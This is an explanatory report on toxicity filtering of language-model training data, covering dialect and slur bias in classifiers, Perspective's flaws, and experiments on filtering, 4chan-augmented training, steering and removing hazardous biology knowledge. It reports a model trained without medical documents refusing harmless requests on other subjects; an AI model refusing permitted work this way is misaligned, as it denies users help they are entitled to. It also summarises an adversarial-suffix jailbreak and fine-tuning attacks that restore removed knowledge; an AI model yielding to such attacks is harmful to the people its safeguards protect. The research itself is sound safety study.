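The list's deletions affected models trained on C4. Google used the corpus to train T5 and the larger Switch Transformer, and it supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a conversational model. Imagen uses T5 to process users' requests, so the list also influenced an image generator.

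EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, used a classifier instead of a banned-word list to build Pile-CC, its Common Crawl collection. The classifier kept pages that resembled a reference set drawn from links that Reddit users had posted and upvoted at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are mostly white and male, and that the site struggled for years with abusive communities whose links probably entered the set. The classifier also checked only whether pages resembled popular links, not whether they were abusive.

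The Technology Innovation Institute, which built the RefinedWeb corpus, filtered pages by web address. It used a list of 4.6 million addresses, which the University of Toulouse maintains mainly to control internet use in schools, and a score based on suspicious words in each page's address. An HPV page on a health department's site would probably pass this filter despite the word "sex" in its text. The developers said their method avoided some of the harm that word lists do to minorities, but Baack notes that nobody had independently checked this. The filter targeted only adult content, so hate speech on an ordinary site could remain.

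### How developers filter now

A recent example is Beam, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much longer process than C4's. The company first sorted web pages by subject, because general-purpose quality rules discarded too much technical writing. It found that one widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in its finished collections of web pages on science, code and mathematics. Like C4's word list, these rules worked badly on kinds of writing their designers had not had in mind.

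Reflection AI then had a language model judge the quality of several hundred thousand pages, and trained a small classifier on those judgments to score the rest. After removing near-duplicates, the company had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Simple rules reduced this to 14.9 trillion, and the classifier reduced it further to 6.7 trillion. Most of the deletion was thus meant to improve quality. These filters probably removed badly written abuse without anyone counting it as abuse, while a well-written hateful essay was more likely to stay.

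Reflection AI knew that taboo subjects could confuse a quality classifier. It tested several classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones about taboo subjects. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a good page above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. Reflection AI's classifier scored 0.91, and FineWeb-Edu, a popular open classifier, scored 0.52. The report gives no separate result for the taboo pages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to them.

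Reflection AI says far less about how it removed offensive material. It used automated filtering to remove "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, a loose term that usually means pornography and sometimes gore or profanity. The company does not define the term, name the method or state how much text it removed. The report doesn't mention slurs or dialect in this context. For future models, the company plans filters aimed at individual harms.

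Many developers disclose even less. When Baack reviewed language models released between 2019 and October 2023, OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's training data, and Meta had published nothing about Llama 2's, although it described the model as open. Baack also found no widely accepted standard for how much harmful text a corpus may contain. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly examined individual datasets rather than comparing filtering methods.

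Deleting useful text may also do more harm now than it did in 2019. Beam was trained on 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text, of which only 5.5 trillion were unique, so the average page appeared about one and a half times. A developer that is already repeating text has more reason to keep the medical pages and court records that a crude filter discards. But outsiders can't tell whether Beam's NSFW filter discards them without the removed pages or the exact rules, which Dodge and colleagues had for C4.

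## How toxicity classifiers treat dialect and reclaimed slurs

A toxicity classifier scores whole sentences, so it could in principle keep the health pages and court judgments that C4's word list deleted. But it learns what counts as toxic from people's ratings. If the raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, the classifier makes the same mistake, and a developer who filters with it removes a larger share of that dialect than of other English.

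### How ratings become scores

To train a classifier, a company has several people rate each comment in a large collection. Perspective's raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". Developers then convert the answers into a number. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, for instance, trained a classifier to predict the share of raters who had called a comment toxic. If y is that share and s is the classifier's score, training reduces

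loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

The classifier's training loss is lowest when its score for a comment equals the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If four of ten raters did, the score with the lowest loss is 0.4, even if all four misunderstood the comment. The classifier also learns which words and spellings tend to go with high ratings, and these affect how it scores comments that nobody has rated.

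*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of bias. Annotation bias comes from raters who don't know a dialect and misread it as toxic. Sampling bias arises because much real abuse targets minorities, so the words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier can then treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, even if the raters were careful. Hartmann and colleagues recount an early case in which Jigsaw found that its own product, Perspective, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published the error and held a public competition on the problem.

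### Raters and African American Language

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave the first clear demonstration for AAL in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. One contained about 25,000 tweets, collected by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and the other about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The more likely a tweet was to be in AAL, the more often raters had labeled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

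The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label to tweets that the raters had not, as a percentage of those tweets.

| Collection and label | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

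The problem did not show in overall accuracy, which on the first collection was higher for the AAL tweets (94.3%) than for the white-aligned ones (87.5%). The classifier scored well on the AAL tweets because raters had labeled the great majority of them offensive and its labels usually matched theirs. The error rates in the table also assume the raters' labels are correct. If raters wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it counted as correct, so the table may understate how much harmless AAL the classifier flagged.

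Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test whether knowing the dialect would change workers' ratings. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and others were told the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said an AAL tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told the likely race.

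The instructions also told the second and third groups that certain words are harmless in AAL. Workers may therefore have been following a hint, or trying not to seem prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows that ratings depend on what raters know about the speaker, though it can't show which ratings were right. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

Perspective showed a similar bias. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two sentences can mean the same thing in AAL. Its scores correlated with AAL at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled collections, but only at about 0.05 in random samples of ordinary tweets. The bias seems strongest where profanity and slurs are common, and slight in everyday conversation.

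### Perspective in its last month

Existing users can score text with Perspective until it closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data.

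Their review describes two faults in Perspective that matter for filtering. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have kept or deleted them based only on their opening lines. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to nontoxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same filter could therefore have produced a different corpus depending on the year it was run.

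Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. Outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against AAL but can't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. The raters' unfamiliarity with AAL is a plausible explanation, but the direct evidence for it comes from the experiment by Sap and colleagues, which used other datasets.

The problem will outlast the service because Jigsaw released its rated comments, and other developers trained classifiers on them. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested one of these classifiers, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAL and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAL tweets and 0.15 for the others. The classifier flagged more of the AAL tweets at every threshold except the two extremes. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real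 differences in what people wrote. The median AAL score was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for much of the difference.

At a high threshold, a classifier may remove very little. *What Are They Filtering Out?* applied several filters to web sentences that mention notable people. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin. Shutterstock's word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, with the highest rate for Western women. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Another popular tool flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

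### Reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ speech

One reclaimed slur strongly influenced the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained. In the second collection, the words that most strongly predicted the label "hateful" were the reclaimed spelling of the best-known slur for Black people and its plural. When the researchers left out every tweet containing either word, the correlation between AAL and "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation between AAL and "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38. A developer could therefore remove much of the correlation with "hateful" by treating one word differently, but this would not remove the correlation with "abusive".

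*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* tested language models on sentences built from 109 templates, each using an LGBTQ slur without contempt. The models often flagged these sentences as harmful. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that in an earlier study by the same researchers, the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. The researchers think the algorithms probably misread language common in queer communities, though higher scores alone don't prove error. The templates are better evidence of error because the researchers knew in advance that none of the uses was derogatory.

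Welbl and colleagues trained a model on text they had filtered strictly with Perspective, then used Perspective to score what the model wrote. Of the passages that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When people rated samples from the most strongly detoxified models, they judged most of the passages that had scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Once a filter has removed most of the abuse, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags, so filtering further on its scores may remove mainly harmless text.

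Whether a chatbot should say a reclaimed slur is a separate question from whether a classifier can recognize one. PsyPost's *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* describes research in which reclaimed homophobic language distressed minority listeners and made prejudice seem more normal to other people. Welbl and colleagues write that a language model has no identity of its own, so it can't use a reclaimed word as a member of the group. Even if a model should avoid writing such words, it has to understand people who use them.

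### How much AAL reaches a training corpus

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AAL in training data. It counts the documents in 12 open corpora that the tweet-based dialect model classified as AAL, using samples of the four largest corpora. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
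| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which had the highest share, is a lightly filtered collection meant for experiments. The researchers expected FineWeb-Edu to have little everyday language of any kind because it keeps only highly educational pages. Among the general corpora, RedPajama had the lowest share, at 0.007%, or about one document in 14,000.

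Even these small figures probably include many errors. Three native speakers of AAL, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, rated 1,054 texts that the dialect model had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts where the model's estimated probability of AAL was between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those where it was 0.9 or higher. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The model can also miss AAL in a document written mostly in another variety of English, so the true total is uncertain.

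Deas and colleagues next ran 16 automated filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. The filters included language detectors, a toxicity classifier and several measures of quality. Half the texts had an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and the other half were equally likely to be in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Since the filters use different scales, the researchers converted each score x to

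z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

with higher values meaning that the filter was more likely to keep the text. On average, 13 of the 16 filters gave AAL texts lower scores. The toxicity classifier was one of the 13, and so was language detection, which is meant only to keep English. This agrees with earlier research cited in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which found that common language detectors are more likely to mistake AAL for a foreign language. Such a filter can remove AAL before anyone checks for toxicity.

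One weakness of the comparison is that many of its "AAL" texts may not be AAL. In C4, annotators confirmed AAL in less than a third of the texts given a probability of 0.8 or higher of being AAL. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, many of the "AAL" texts in this test were lists of keywords, which a quality filter should reject. The researchers also tested the filters on AAL from known sources, and most filters rated transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics. That is encouraging, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it.

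### The case against simply keeping the text

Turning off the filters would not give a model a good picture of how speakers of African American Language (AAL) talk. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author, and others were posts by companies imitating AAL to sell things. At least 12% of the documents that the dialect model classified as AAL shared phrases of eight or more tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

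The annotators also judged 28.9% of the African American Language texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both shares were higher in the version of C4 that wasn't filtered with the word list, so the list removed many such texts. Many of the texts it missed contained respelled banned words.

These percentages are rough because the annotators seldom agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes, compared with 0.747 for whether a text contained AAL. The researchers deliberately left "appropriate" and "stereotype" loosely defined to get each annotator's own view. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean the annotators were careless, but it does make one native speaker's judgment a shaky basis for deleting or labeling a text.

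The word list had a less obvious effect on grammar. AAL speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running". Deas and colleagues detected this feature more often than any other before the list was applied, but much less often afterward. AAL's grammatical features vary with region and class, so the list may have removed more of some speakers' language than of others'.

### What happens to the model

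Finding that a filter removes AAL doesn't by itself show that the resulting model handles AAL worse. Two experiments from 2021 tested this directly.

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in four separate ways. The first method trained it further on nontoxic comments. The second and third steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The researchers measured the first three by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

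Perplexity rose on all the harmless tweets, but it rose most on AAL tweets and tweets that mentioned minorities. With one steering method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities. The AAL tweets were versions of the white-aligned ones with the same meaning, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAL tweets as on white-aligned ones. The strongest setting of another steering method raised that ratio to almost 400, but it damaged the model too badly for practical use.

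Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. They rated the detoxified models less toxic than the original, but found that these models wrote worse continuations for AAL and were especially likely to change the subject. Some of the general decline may have come from training the detoxification methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets.

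None of those methods removes text before pretraining. Welbl and colleagues tested that approach by training models with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 removed 15%, 43% and 78% of the documents. These thresholds are far stricter than the 0.8 used in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, so the results may exaggerate the effect of a milder filter.

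Given a harmless opening, the unfiltered model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest filter reduced that chance to 17%. But filtering also raised the model's loss more on AAL tweets than on white-aligned ones, and the unfiltered model's loss was already higher on AAL tweets (5.53, against 4.77). Filtering likewise raised the loss more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans.

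When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective labeled continuations toxic more often after AAL prompts (22%) than after white-aligned ones (14%). But human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A team that relied on Perspective would have concluded that its model still responded more abusively to AAL speakers, and might have filtered even more strictly.

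Loss can also understate a filter's bias. The researchers proved that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of what a model writes, it raises the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is about 0.05. A filter could therefore block nearly every passage about some group and barely change the measured loss, so a small gap in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is evidence of it.

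### What this means for speakers

The two experiments show that detoxified models predict AAL less well, and Xu and colleagues also show that they continue it less well. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot gives AAL speakers worse answers. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers might have to switch to white-aligned English to get good service, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on filtered text will understand these communities less. Both inferences are reasonable, but the experiments used small base models, and a larger model with more varied training might make up some of the loss. Deas and colleagues studied only corpora and filters, so their work can't settle the question either.

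Speakers of African American Language (AAL) don't necessarily want a chatbot to talk the way they do. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. A model that serves them well may need to read AAL fluently but seldom write it. Deleting AAL from the training data makes it harder for the model to learn to read it, while leaving it in unlabeled does nothing to discourage the model from writing it.

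## What models lose and keep when text is removed from training

Deleting abusive text from a corpus makes a base model less abusive. In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to measure this that later studies adopted. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective's toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. A model writes 25 short continuations of each first half. The researchers count the first halves for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher, so the result describes a model's worst behavior more than its usual behavior.

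GPT-2 wrote something toxic after 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-3, over a thousand times larger, did almost the same (87% and 50%). Further training on documents that Perspective rated harmless lowered GPT-2's figures to 59% and 23%, while further training on toxic documents instead raised them to 96% and 77%. Blocking the original GPT-2 from writing any word on Shutterstock's list lowered them only to 81% and 43%.

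Further training tests deletion only indirectly, because it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from its original corpus. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested deletion directly by training models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, with and without filters. One filter removed texts that contained a banned word, and the other removed texts that Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, scored above 0.25. They replaced the deleted texts with clean ones so that every model saw the same amount of text. The table shows how often a billion-parameter model wrote at least one toxic continuation.

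| Training text | After toxic openings | After harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 84.8% | 33.5% |
| Word list filter | 63.7% | 26.0% |
| Classifier filter | 51.3% | 20.1% |

Across all openings, the classifier filter reduced the figure by about 40%, and the word list reduced it by about 24%. The comparison favors the classifier filter because Detoxify both filtered the training text and scored the continuations. Coalson and colleagues rescored the continuations with a second classifier, trained to detect stereotyping and other abuse without crude words. By its scores, the classifier filter reduced the figure by only 27%.

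The filters seemed to do the models little harm. The models predicted ordinary web text as well as before, and their accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell from 50.9% to 49.1% with the classifier filter. But the researchers had removed from both tests anything that scored 0.25 or more, so neither test could show whether the models had become worse at reading abuse.

Even the filtered model wrote something toxic after half of the toxic prompts. Coalson and colleagues suspected that filters miss the texts that contribute most to toxic output, so they estimated each training document's contribution, deleted the documents with the highest estimates and retrained a small model. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half lowered it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

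The paper's own method keeps the text but trains the model to give a low probability to the 2% of tokens that seem to contribute most to toxicity. The billion-parameter model then wrote something toxic after 6.5% of prompts, compared with 35.7% for the classifier filter. Its general ability declined, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 22.2.

### Stricter filters and weaker detection

Coalson and colleagues tried one threshold for their classifier, while Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tried five and also measured how well the models could recognize abuse. They started with a version of C4 without the word-list filter and removed every document that Perspective scored above the threshold. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the corpus. They also trained one on C4 with the original word-list filter and another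 on an "inverse" version with the least toxic documents removed.

To test detection, they trained each model further on labeled examples of abuse and measured how reliably it ranked abusive texts above harmless ones. They also tested the models on questions about web pages, books, science and everyday life. The last two columns of the table give the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

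| Version of C4 | Text kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Detecting abuse | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Everything | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
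| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 79% | 31.8% | −1.8 | not given |

Stricter filters produced models that wrote less abuse but were worse at detecting it. The model trained on the highest proportion of toxic text detected it best. The word list and the classifier with a 0.5 threshold removed similar amounts of text and harmed detection equally, but the classifier reduced toxic output more, especially after toxic prompts.

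Most of the changes in detection are small, and they may be due to chance because Longpre and colleagues could afford to train each model only once. Their paper reports two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, and these differ by 1.9 points on one of the four detection tests, though the averages nearly match. The drop at the strictest threshold is harder to attribute to chance. Scores fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points on the two tests designed to be difficult for classifiers, and by less than two points on the other two. A model trained on heavily filtered text can apparently still learn to recognize ordinary abuse from labeled examples, but has more trouble with the harder cases.

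The researchers acknowledge that the poorer answers to questions may simply result from the filtered corpus containing less text. But another of their experiments suggests that what a filter removes matters more than how much it removes. They also filtered C4 for quality, keeping text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. At its strictest, this filter discarded more than half the corpus, yet the model trained on the remaining text answered questions slightly better than the one trained on everything.

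Quality filtering also made the models 7% to 11% more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, since a quality filter keeps them for their well-edited sentences even though they contain a good deal of swearing and sex. But removing the highest-quality text instead had almost the same effect, and the researchers could not explain why. Developers such as Reflection AI, which filters mainly for quality, can't assume that a cleaner-looking corpus will produce a less toxic base model.

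Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to detect toxicity during pretraining and deal with its toxic output afterward. The value of this advice depends on how well the later correction works on a model trained on a lot of abusive text.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. Earlier research had found that post-training only bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text and doesn't remove it. They reasoned that if the ability survives anyway, the model might as well learn clearly what toxicity is, so that a later correction can target it.

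Their argument depends on an idea they call entanglement. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, its activations. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space that these numbers describe, so that moving the activations along one direction makes the text more toxic, for example, and moving them back makes it less so. A model usually has more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, and some directions have to overlap. If toxicity overlaps with, say, the direction for informal speech, then pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it stiff and formal. For a concept i whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, Li and colleagues define

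entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

The researchers first studied a tiny model with four dimensions, which had to learn twelve repeating patterns. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, the directions representing it were more entangled than those for the other patterns. As the researchers added examples of the rare group, its entanglement fell toward the average for the others, about 0.8. Filtering a corpus makes toxicity rare, so by analogy, a model trained on filtered text should represent toxicity less distinctly.

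For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, for every version and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up from 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers trained each version twice from different random starting points. Because they kept the C4 text constant, the 4chan posts never replaced clean text, but versions with a larger share of 4chan posts were also trained on more text overall.

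Adding 4chan text did no obvious harm to the models' general ability. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these models did poorly. The average over eight other tests hardly changed.

Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. If a probe can separate toxic from harmless text, the head represents the difference. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. But the 25% model had more heads with highly accurate probes, and a correction would use those heads.

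### Correcting the models afterward

Li and colleagues most closely studied a correction called steering, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. While the model writes, a program shifts the activations of the 30 attention heads that best detect toxicity away from the toxic direction by a weak, medium or strong amount. The researchers also tried a polite instruction in the prompt and two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred.

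They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective, using openings from Gehman and colleagues and from Toxigen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups. The last two columns give each model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Gehman's openings, clean data | Gehman's openings, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
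| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

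The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. Weak steering lowered its Toxigen score to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the clean model, and the two still predicted ordinary text about equally well.

Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores but badly damaged the model trained on 4chan, raising its perplexity from 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23). The fair comparison is therefore between settings that do similar damage. On Toxigen the 4chan model still has a clear advantage, since weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage. On Gehman and colleagues' openings the advantage nearly disappears. The 4chan model scored 14.28 for toxicity with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 13.33 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.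 The benefit of training on 4chan may therefore be largest for text about minority groups, a frequent target of abuse there.

The DPO comparison is more useful to most developers because it resembles the post-training they already do. With DPO, the 4chan text reduced toxicity on both tests and barely raised the loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's toxicity was only about two points lower on each test.

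Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell until the share of 4chan text reached 10%, then rose, though it stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% and had started to rise by 20%. Li and colleagues don't explain why toxicity rose again, and they tell developers to find the best amount by experiment. They included the 25% mixture only to make sure they had passed the best amount, and they advise against using it.

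The models were also tested against an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 requests, so the difference between the two reduced rates could be chance, and strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at writing any text.

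Li and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether to filter toxic data, though they call it a definitive answer. They used C4 as their clean corpus but didn't test restoring the text that C4's word list had removed, which is far more varied than the concentrated abuse of 4chan. Ten percent is also more than twice the share of toxic pages that *Towards Safer Pretraining* found in Common Crawl, so a developer who only stopped filtering would not reach it.

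### Knowledge that stays deleted

Training on bad text does not always make a model easier to control, and the evidence on instructions for making weapons favors removing them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and found that the resulting models still lacked that knowledge after attempts to train it back in.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. One version of the filter removed every page that contained at least two of the terms. In another version, for the last part of training, a classifier reviewed the flagged pages and restored the harmless ones. The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous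 knowledge.

When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge and common sense. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred.

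The strict version of this filter is a word list that removed about 8% of the documents. It could work better than Shutterstock's list because technical virology terms seldom appear outside texts on biology, while slurs and the word "sex" appear in all kinds of writing. But it was still imprecise, because its terms included "pathogen" and O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. They warn that the loss may have had effects that standard tests don't detect.

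The researchers also tried rewriting the dangerous documents to contain false information, which would have kept the subject in the corpus without the accurate facts. This didn't work. Training on the altered documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough vocabulary to guess well.

The filtered models had one clear weakness. Although deletion had removed the facts, the models could still understand and use them when the question came with a passage containing the answer.

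*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes similar work by Chen and colleagues (2025), published by Anthropic, which used classifiers to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford regard both studies as good evidence that deleting documents works for such subjects, but they asked whether a developer could delete less text. A long history of a war may contain only two sentences on treating wounds, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole history.

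The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but is not trained to predict them, similar to the SLUNG method that Wang and colleagues apply to toxic text. In the other, a placeholder replaces the marked tokens so that the model never sees them.

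The placeholder version removed the most knowledge. A developer using unfiltered text would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained this way, compared with about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with whole documents deleted. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, and lost little or nothing on other subjects. One filtered model's answer to an ordinary health question was that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Filtering became more effective as the models grew.

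### Recognizing a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford found that a probe could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They had expected the filtered models to be hard to control, because a model that knows no medicine might be unable to tell which questions are medical, and so be unable to learn to refuse them.

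The largest models were then trained to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests on other subjects nearly as often as medical ones.

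This seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues, whose filtered models were worse at recognizing what the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford think the tasks differ. To identify a medical question, a model only has to detect words that were rare in its training data. Abusive text, such as "People like you should not be allowed to live here", mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so the model has to identify it from how the writer uses them.

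One of their further tests supports this explanation. The filtered models could tell that a text was about medicine, the subject missing from their training, but struggled to tell whether it was about neurology or infectious disease. Telling an attack from a quotation or a joke between friends is probably more like distinguishing those two branches, because all three can contain the same slur, and noticing that the word is unfamiliar does not help to separate them.

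O'Brien and colleagues offer a different but compatible account, which they present as speculation. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly every source of it. Toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and requires no precise knowledge, since a model can form an insult from ordinary words and grammar. On this view, filtering the training data can remove a body of knowledge from a model but can only make toxic behavior less common.

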